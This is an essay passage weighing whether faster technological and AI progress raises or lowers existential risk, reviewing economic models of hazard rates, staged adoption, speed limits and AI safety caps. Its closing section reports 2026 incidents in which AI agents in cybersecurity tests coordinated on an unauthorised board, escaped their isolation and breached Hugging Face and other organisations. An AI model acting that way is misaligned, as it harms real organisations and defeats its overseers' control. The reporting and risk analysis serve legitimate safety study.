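| A hundred later generations count too, and would get the long lives anyway | just under 1 percent |

Income growth, which Andreessen and Cowen put at the centre of the case for speed, matters least once the possible gains include much longer lives. Leaving it out of the calculation then lowers the highest justifiable risk by one percentage point. Anyone using these figures to justify a risk above about one in six has to argue that AI will greatly lengthen the lives of people now living, and that nothing safer would do so in time.

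Aaronson's 2 percent estimate for AI is below the limit in every row except the first and the last. The first row requires a price for life that nobody pays. The last row is much harder to dismiss, because it requires only that future people matter, that waiting would make the technology safe, and that humanity would survive the wait, although a long enough wait has its own dangers.

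## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Waiting for a technology to become safe makes sense only if humanity survives the wait. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster, even if some new technologies are dangerous. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who wrote a widely read forecast of superintelligence. Their economic model underlies Pethokoukis's claim that slowing down may be the biggest risk of all.

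Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk depends mostly on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year they exist brings some chance of war. Transition risk comes with each new step, however long the step takes. In 1942, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was a transition risk tied to the first test, and delaying the test by ten years would not have changed the risk unless someone used the time to check the calculations.

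Suppose that the world needs 100 years to get from its present technology to a level at which it is safe, and that the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year until then. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. At double speed, the transition takes 50 years and the probability falls to 9.5 percent. Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten inventions along the way, each with a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98^10, again 18 percent, whether people make the ten inventions in a century or a decade.

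Pethokoukis does not distinguish risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each step. In Faster, Please!, he writes that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. That is true of the danger from AI systems already in use between steps. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, going faster does not by itself reduce it, because all ten still have to be taken.

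### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A) dt.

If technology only ever advances, the world passes through each level once. The time it spends in a thin slice of levels, dA, is dA divided by the speed of progress there. The same total can therefore be written as a sum over levels of technology:

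X = ∫ [δ(A) / speed at A] dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so if the world crosses a range of levels faster, it faces less risk in that range and the same risk elsewhere. Doubling the speed at every level halves X.

Faster progress can lower total risk while raising it in the near term, so people living through the acceleration might reasonably think it had made them less safe. Suppose the world must pass through three eras, each of which takes 50 years at the present speed. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in the first era, 0.4 percent in the second, 0.1 percent in the third and zero afterwards. The hazards add up to 0.3, which gives a total risk of 26 percent. If people get through the first era in 25 years and then return to the old speed, they reach the more dangerous second era 25 years early. The risk over the first 50 years rises from 5 percent to 12 percent, but the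 total risk falls to 24 percent because the first era is shorter and the other two last as long as before. In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

If the danger never fades, X is infinite and catastrophe comes sooner or later. A temporary burst of progress doesn't change that, but a permanently higher speed sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent divided by the level of technology. If the level rises by one every year, the yearly hazards add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … percent, which grows without limit. If the level rises with the square of the number of years, they add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … percent, which never exceeds 1.65 percent, so the total risk for all time stays below 2 percent.

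Stopping altogether is the worst policy in this model, because it holds the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such resets kept happening, one would presumably end in disaster.

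Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk depends partly on how risk is measured. A world that stops advancing at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year would last about a thousand years on average, while one that hurries on to a permanent rate of 1 percent would last about a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the chance of surviving forever, which is zero in both worlds, so by their measure the two are equally bad, though most people would much rather live in the first. Their paper acknowledges that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's expected life when catastrophe is certain in the end.

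### Richer societies buy more safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. New technology seems to have raised it over the past century, and speeding up in the unsupported hope that this trend will reverse is an unattractive policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that growth itself tends to reverse the trend, because safety is a luxury good. As people grow richer, they will give up more consumption to protect themselves, as in Jones's AI model.

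In the model, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. They lose the rest by banning profitable but dangerous products or by paying for protection, such as systems that detect new diseases. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same. If people instead keep their old standard of living and put all the new wealth into safety, x halves, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, or one half.

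A planner who weighs consumption against survival sacrifices nothing at first, because people are poor and the danger is small. In the simulation, which might be taken to start in 1949, the hazard rate rises by 2 percent a year, to about 0.1 percent today. About 25 years from now, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent of its value each year. This rise and fall in risk resembles the Kuznets curve, economists' name for the pattern in which harms such as pollution grow worse as a poor country develops and then improve once it is rich.

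Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful before the growth arrives, because they have more to lose. But these results depend on risk aversion, which also mattered greatly in Jones's calculations. If it is above 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough for the world to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the time that has passed. The total hazard then grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so catastrophe is certain.

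The benefits of speed in the simulation are smaller than the paper's conclusions might suggest. Even with the best policy, the world has only a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onwards. Jumping ten years ahead would skip a decade of risk totalling about 1.1 percent, which would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the rush added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent, the jump would do more harm than good.

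There is some evidence that rich societies buy more safety. They devote a growing share of their research and spending to health, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. Most of this spending protects the people who pay for it or their fellow citizens, whereas most of the benefit of preventing human extinction goes to foreigners and people not yet born. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars on preventing extinction in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its income. They think this figure greatly understates what societies sacrifice for safety, because it leaves out the products that regulations keep off the market and the precautions people take against smaller disasters.

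### Doubts that the danger will fall

Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before a long safe one. The philosopher David Thorstad complains that they have mostly asserted this without defending it. He considered a 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for this view, but still rejected it. According to *Summary*, a forum post that condenses his paper, Thorstad objected that the model made the danger depend on consumption, whereas technology plausibly drives the worst risks. If so, a society's willingness to consume less is no strong reason to expect those risks to shrink.

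Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this criticism does not apply to the current model, which does make the hazard rate rise directly with technology. But Thorstad's doubt also applies to another assumption, that β is larger than α. If the two were equal, a society that put all its new wealth into safety would only keep the hazard rate constant. If α were larger, the danger would grow faster than people could pay to reduce it, and they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. Nobody has measured either number for existential catastrophes. The assumption is plausible for pollution, which countries have cleaned up while growing richer, but engineered viruses might be much cheaper to make than to stop.

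Thorstad's doubt is also a problem for people who favor caution. If the hazard rate stays at 0.2 percent a year forever, humanity can expect to last another 500 years, whatever it does about this decade's dangers. Averting one of those dangers would then preserve a future of centuries rather than millions of years.

Another objection is that real governments, unlike the planner, compete with each other. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The United States, for example, was the richest country in the world when it built most of its nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a sufficiently bad policy could overturn their result, and cite an argument that Shulman co-wrote that present policy is far from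 the best.

Advocates of permissionless innovation should also be careful about citing this model, because in it faster progress lowers risk partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. The paper says Andreessen's manifesto might be read as claiming that societies should never sacrifice much for safety, and adds that nothing in the model supports that view.

### Russian roulette

Years before his work on AI, Charles Jones asked in *Life and Growth* (2010) what a society should do if nearly every new idea is beneficial but a rare one kills vast numbers of people. He compared this to Russian roulette and asked whether people should at some point decide they are rich enough and stop playing.

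In Charles Jones's simplest model, each generation chooses how fast to grow, and faster growth brings a higher death rate. With risk aversion of one half, and a value for the danger chosen for convenience, every generation makes itself five times richer than the last and accepts a 33 percent chance of death. If the deaths come all at once, as in a nuclear war, the economy grows rapidly until the catastrophe ends it. With risk aversion of 1 or more, each generation chooses slower growth than the one before, until both growth and the danger stop. This happens because richer people gain less from extra consumption and would rather have more time to live. Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI, with the example of someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack and would rather live another day than have it for breakfast too. *Life and Growth* (2016), the published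 article, retains the conclusion that the best rate of growth may be far below what is feasible, and in some cases zero.

In the pure form of roulette, the risk depends on how many rounds people play. Stopping after five of the ten inventions in the earlier example cuts the risk from 18 to 9.6 percent. Making all ten more slowly leaves it at 18 percent, just as drawing more slowly from Bostrom's urn would not change the colour of the balls. The roulette model therefore gives a reason to stop inventing or to skip the most dangerous inventions, but not, on its own, to slow down.

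Slowing down helps if haste makes each round more dangerous. People in a hurry may skip tests, or begin a second experiment before they have the results of the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. A step takes half as long at double speed, so the risk of each step is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, speed has no effect, as in roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the hazard that each step adds. The next table applies this to the earlier example:

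| Source of danger | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent a year for 100 years at present speed | 33 percent | 18 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Ten steps at 2 percent each, whatever the speed | 18 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| Ten steps at 2 percent each at present speed, with ζ = 2 | 9.6 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent |
| Half the hazard of the first row and half of the third | 22 percent | 18 percent | 22 percent |

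In the last row, the world is already moving at the safest speed. More generally, when ζ is 2, the safest speed is the present speed multiplied by the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk. The safest speed is therefore twice the present one if state risk is four times as large as transition risk, and half the present one if state risk is a quarter as large. Two people can accept the same model and still recommend opposite policies if one mainly fears existing nuclear weapons and the other mainly fears the first superintelligence.

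*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) leads with a narrower claim than its 2024 draft, which called the supposed tradeoff between growth and survival "typically illusory". The new version claims only that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that there is no such tradeoff below this rate. This claim is more defensible, and it leaves open whether the world is now above or below that rate. Some readers have missed the change. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, concludes that people should outrun risk and that waiting never removes it. Yet it also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate grows more than in proportion to the rate of experiments.

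A good policy response can soften this effect, since people who see more danger will take more precautions. In the 2024 draft, once a society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, speeding up can lower transition risk even when ζ is well above 1. The draft notes that this result is partly an artefact of its formula, in which one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time. Testing sewage for new viruses works like that because it covers all the laboratories in a city at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

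### When safety keeps its own calendar

The formula for state risk applies only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this condition fails. Suppose the annual hazard rate is 1 percent (a figure added here for illustration) multiplied by the level of technology and by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. Safety then improves at the same pace however fast technology advances.

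If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate summed over all future time is 0.02, which means a total risk of about 2 percent. If faster progress makes technology grow like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but too slowly for its sum to stay finite. The total risk reaches 17 percent after a century and 86 percent after 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving forever drops from about 98 percent to zero.

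Much of what protects people doesn't speed up when technology does. Legislatures meet at the same intervals however fast engineers work, and treaties take years to negotiate. It is less clear whether this holds for safety research, since better technology may speed it up too. The economist Li Gan has built a model of AI around that uncertainty.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a company whose AI, if developed at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. State risk comes from running the current model, and transition risk comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. At full speed, the estimated chance of losing control at some point during this period is 75 percent. This estimate, like the scenario's other figures, comes from the judgement of the AI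 Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement.

If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by limiting the company's research computing raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous models. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applied to a period of months. If safety research works about as well as the forecasters think, the company can reduce the risk to 2 percent by spending a year on safety alone and then repeating its original development schedule, with spare computing power going to safety throughout. If the research is only 69 percent as productive as they think, the risk is still only 8 percent.

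Gan also finds that a pause can help even when nobody learns anything from it. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company keeps acquiring chips while it waits and then moves faster through the levels at which its models are most dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company spends that year using a more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause would shrink or disappear if catching up quickly made each training step riskier, as it would with ζ above 1.

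### What a year of science is worth

In biology, faster progress may bring dangers sooner without bringing protection from them sooner. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether philanthropists should pay to speed up science as a whole. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But science may also soon let many more people design deadly viruses. To weigh the benefits against this risk, he compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. The pause deprives people of a year's worth of progress in income and health, but it also delays the period of heightened biological danger by a year.

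In Clancy's model, the dangerous period ends when something transforms society, perhaps advanced AI, and the date doesn't depend on how fast ordinary science moves. An extra year of science therefore adds a year of danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the extra year would only make the dangerous period start and end earlier.

For disasters that civilisation survives, Clancy finds that science is clearly worth having. That would change only if the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 percent of the world's population, or 12 million people, a year. He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them experts and half forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions, spent dozens of hours debating such risks. The experts' answers imply an average of about 3 million deaths a year, and the forecasters' answers imply about 170,000.

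Extinction risk is much harder to settle. The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of 1 in 4,375 once the dangerous period begins, and the forecasters' answers imply 1 in 625,000. In Clancy's more realistic model of health, a year of science is worth about as much as 8 to 11 days of everyone's present life. If the future after the dangerous period is worth 95 years of present life, a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 95 × 365 / 4,375, or about 8 days, which cancels the benefit. So anyone who trusts the experts and values the future at more than about a century of present life should not want science to go faster. With the forecasters' estimate, that threshold rises to about 19,000 years.

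Clancy leans towards the forecasters, but the answer depends on one small probability on which the two groups differ by a factor of about 140, and there is no record of engineered pandemics to check either estimate against. He also considers the possibility that the dangerous knowledge is already public. In that case, pausing science would not delay the danger, and the returns to science would be positive at any level of danger short of certain death.

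Better science might reduce the danger as well as make it arrive sooner. A reform that speeds science up by a year would lower extinction risk overall only if it made the yearly risk about 2 percent smaller from then on. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent. This suggests that general progress would not reduce the risk enough, and that research should target the danger directly.

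### Speeding up only the protective technologies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may well do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all technology. To see why, suppose a biological weapon becomes easy to make in 20 years, a complete defence arrives in 40, and the hazard rate in between is 0.5 percent a year.

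| Change of plan | Years of danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9.5 percent |
| Everything happens twice as fast | 10 | 4.9 percent |
| Everything happens half as fast | 40 | 18 percent |
| Only the weapon comes 10 years sooner | 30 | 14 percent |
| Only the defence comes 10 years sooner | 10 | 4.9 percent |
| The defence comes 10 years sooner and the weapon 10 years later | 0 | 0 |

In this example, bringing the defence forward by ten years does as much good as doubling the speed of all technology, and it should take far fewer resources. Bostrom, who prefers this approach to a general halt, has long called it differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes his 2014 definition, which includes technologies that reduce natural risks among those to speed up.

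Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a wider audience in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay he wrote partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has been enormously good and that delaying it usually does harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that markets won't always choose the right direction. He called his position "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants more work on technologies such as clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read.

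Buterin favours defence for political as much as technical reasons. He argues that people look to a strong ruler for protection where attack is easy, but that small communities can look after themselves if they are easy to defend, and he cites the mountains that helped Switzerland stay free. He hopes better protection will make much of the surveillance in Bostrom's proposal unnecessary, and he distrusts any plan that leaves advanced AI to a single company or government.

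The oldest objection is that nobody can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones in advance. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". He said that military secrecy held for perhaps five years at best, and that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten. Many cases support him. For example, researchers who study how a virus might become more dangerous, so that they can prepare a vaccine, also learn how to make it more dangerous. Even a perfect missile shield would not be purely defensive, because a country that no longer feared retaliation could attack more freely.

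Clancy reasonably replies that five years might be very valuable if a transformation of society is near. The objection is also weaker against funding defensive technology than against restricting dangerous technology. A government can tell that an air filter would be hard to use as a weapon without classifying every technology. It can leave doubtful cases alone and fund the clear ones, which companies tend to neglect because much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy the product. To restrict dangerous research, it has to decide which research is dangerous, often before anyone knows the results, and persuade other countries to restrict it too.

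Advanced AI makes the sorting much harder because it is general-purpose. A model that can find software flaws can help a program's owner repair them or a criminal exploit them, and a model that understands proteins well enough to design a medicine may be able to design a poison. Gan notes that outsiders have trouble telling AI companies' safety research from their research that makes models more capable.

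General AI also raises the question of which dangerous technology should come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* discusses whether superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect humanity from other dangers. It cites Ord's estimates for this century of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other man-made ones. Together these come to about 8 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk, but would arrive in time only if people hurried, then hurrying would reduce total risk as long as it raised the risk from AI by less than about 8 percentage points. But hurrying also leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which could easily raise the risk from AI by more than that.

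Buterin came to think that defence alone might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he considered it quite possible that AI would match human abilities within about three years and far exceed them about three years later. Defences such as air filters and secure software take longer to spread around the world, so he wrote that people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. He first suggested making those who use, deploy and develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so that no government could exempt its own.

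This emergency brake would stop a laboratory using AI to design vaccines as well as one training a dangerous model, while nuclear weapons and existing viruses remained as dangerous as before. Buterin defends it by arguing that a year in which people treat the danger as an emergency can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. If he is right, the brake could lower total risk even if the state risk in the meantime is considerable. But if people spent the year arguing over when to restart the chips, the brake would mostly add a year of exposure to existing dangers.

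## Whether adoption can proceed in small, reversible steps

Few people want to switch off most of the world's computing power, so most proposals for caution involve adopting new technology in stages. Society could then act somewhat like a gambler following the Kelly rule, who stakes part of his money and keeps the rest. Several readers of Scott Alexander's essay thought that AI already develops this way, through many separate bets. In their view, people built separate programs to play chess, draw pictures and answer questions, and each could have failed without harming the others. They thought people should make larger bets if these keep succeeding and smaller ones if one goes badly.

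Alexander worries that a faulty AI may appear to work until people have installed it everywhere. Small bets protect people only if a small failure comes before the large one and resembles it. Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would be fatal at full scale, and its developers try it on a small scale first. If the trial has a 90 percent chance of exposing such a fault, a trial that finds no fault lowers the probability of one to 1.1 percent. If the trial has only a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the probability falls only to 9.1 percent.

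Ten such weak trials would lower the probability to 3.7 percent if each had an independent chance of exposing the fault. But if all ten miss it for the same reason, such as the fault appearing only in more capable systems, the nine trials after the first add no evidence. The number of projects therefore matters less than whether the early ones can reveal what would go wrong with the later ones.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

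*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which adopting a technology in stages works. Each of its many industries uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the industries using it can switch back, while others are stuck with it and the damage. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

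An industry should switch to the new technology once the gain from using it this year exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the value of what it would then lose. In the paper's example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology will be unable to switch back.

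In the safest industry in the example, the damage would just cancel the output. The industry's chance of getting stuck in the first year is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, and if it did, it would lose output worth 50 times what it now produces in a year. The expected loss is a quarter of a year's output, so the new technology would have to be 25 percent better to be worth adopting at once, but it starts out no better than the old one.

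Under the formula, the safest industry should wait about 18 years to adopt the new technology. By then the probability of a disaster has fallen to 9 percent, and the new technology is about 11 percent better than the old one because it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster. The most dangerous industries, where the damage would be five times the output, should wait about 40 years.

If the new technology improves faster still, by 1.8 points a year more than the old one, the safest industry should start after only about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the long wait. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology is worse to be stuck with. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects it. The usual case for speed treats a more promising technology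 as a reason to hurry. That is true where the damage would be smaller than the output, but when the damage would be large, faster growth is a reason to wait.

Companies left to themselves would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption in every industry without changing the order, so they suggest barring the most dangerous uses until people know more.

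The disaster in this model falls short of ruin, because industries that waited carry on as before, and so do those that can switch back. If the new technology could kill everyone, staying out would not protect an industry. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, rejects that last assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He thinks that many harms are discovered only when people use AI in earnest. His model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses for which people have adopted AI.

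Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and that it has a 25 percent chance of being harmful. Benefit and damage cancel on average, so people who could never learn whether AI is harmful would be indifferent to adopting it. If people can learn this by using AI and can undo adoption, they should adopt it everywhere at once. They break even on average in the first period, find out whether AI is harmful, and keep it in the second period only if it is safe. With the second period counted at 90 percent of the first, this plan is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.675.

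The prospect of learning can even justify a first period that loses money on average, as long as the chance of harm is below about 39 percent. (The Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, version of the paper has a sign error in the formula for this limit, which would raise it to 61 percent.)

If people cannot undo adoption, any damage from what they adopt in the first period continues in the second, even after they discover it. They should then adopt AI in only half its uses at first, and the plan is worth 0.169, a quarter of its value when adoption is reversible. For this reason Gans (2024), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, also called for changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI easier to withdraw. For example, a hospital can switch the system off if it keeps staff who can work without it.

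Gans wrote mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is convincing for those harms. It fails for ruin, because if discovering the danger is fatal, there is no second period in which to use what people have learned. They have to learn about such a danger without putting the technology into full use.

A technology can be adopted in small, reversible steps by testing it on a limited group of users first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must first test it in a controlled setting. After the trial, the regulator either allows the release or makes the developer withdraw the algorithm. They prefer this to taxing harmful AI because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each one believes. A developer who wrongly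 thinks a product is safe will expect to pay little tax and will release it anyway.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A company usually knows more about its AI than a regulator does. It may also gain more than the public if the AI succeeds and suffer less if it fails. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how much the company has learned or how reckless it is. In their model, people learn both by scaling a technology up and by waiting, and nobody can scale it back down.

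Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only the evidence it can see. That pace becomes the company's maximum, which the regulator revises as new evidence comes in. For example, it might allow a diagnostic system in 5 percent of hospitals this year and 20 percent next year, but stay at 5 percent if patients come to harm.

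If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, it will expand as fast as the limit allows, and the public does exactly as well as under the regulator's own plan. If the company has private evidence of a fault, it may slow down. A company that gains more from success than the public does, or loses less from failure, will slow down only when the public would want it to, so the public then does better than under the regulator's plan. Favorable private evidence makes no difference, because the company still has to obey the limit. The public never does worse on average than if the regulator had run the technology itself, and no other policy can guarantee more.

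Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that, under some conditions, this is the only policy among those with such a guarantee that a regulator will never have reason to abandon later. That matters because a company that expects the rules to change can try to influence how they change.

The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company might know or want, but it doesn't cover the harm the technology might do. If the regulator's own best plan carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, the speed limit may carry the same risk. The limit can also adapt only to evidence that the regulator receives. If a dangerous system gives no sign of danger until it is too late to prevent a disaster, a regulator who raises the limit after each year without warning signs will be allowing faster adoption of that system.

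### A cap on danger and a deadline

Li Gan's model of an AI company includes a danger of that kind. The scenario lasts 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three. The company has a 71 percent chance of getting through the first 15 months safely. If it does, it has a clean record but faces a 65 percent chance of catastrophe in the final three months. A company that had taken a larger step after each success would then be moving fastest when it should be most careful.

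Gan examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project to regulate the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and governments would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. But American officials also want to stay ahead of China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. So Gan adds a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

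Whether a government can promise both the cap and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is. In the scenario, if no safety research had been done, running the most advanced model for a month would carry a 94 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the cap at a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut that model's hazard rate by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings.

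If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. Whatever policy it follows, it can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

Even at 57 percent, the company would have no computing power left to develop the model. Under Gan's plan, the company spends a year on safety alone, then follows the original schedule, and keeps both promises at 69 percent. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the development work that would have taken half of its computers takes only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety.

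At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with the 75 percent that the AI Futures Project assumes for full speed. That 75 percent applies to research at its full assumed productivity. If research were less productive, full speed would be even more dangerous.

Under the plan, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies would agree to or could afford. If a government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan would be enough. The company would spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then give customers about 39 percent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Knowing more about how productive safety research is would therefore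 be very valuable, even if the research itself did not improve.

Nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan's figure comes from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan also cites forecasters who give much lower risks. One group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk is lower and the cap falls in proportion, the plan needs the same productivity as before.

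The starting risk affects whether the plan's added safety justifies the services it gives up. Suppose that services count only if people survive to use them. With a starting risk of 75 percent, the plan delivers about 80 percent of full-speed services on average (0.87 × 0.92), while full speed delivers little more than a quarter. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the plan would cut the risk to about 0.6 percent and deliver about 86 percent of the services, while full speed would deliver at least 90 percent. In that case, someone who cared only about the next five years of AI services should prefer full speed, but anyone who also cares about surviving beyond those five years has a strong reason to prefer the plan.

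The plan depends on whether what researchers learn from early models stays useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to the ninth month. That supports Bostrom's advice to pause late. But a late pause cannot undo risks already taken, and in this version it cuts the total risk to 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent from pausing at the start.

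The cap alone gives much less protection than it seems to. A company that ran exactly at the limit for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan does better because its hazard stays far below the cap for most of that time. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, although the company would still need time to learn how to meet it.

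### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in its *Brief independent investigation*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

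Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and stopped some other training for two weeks. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

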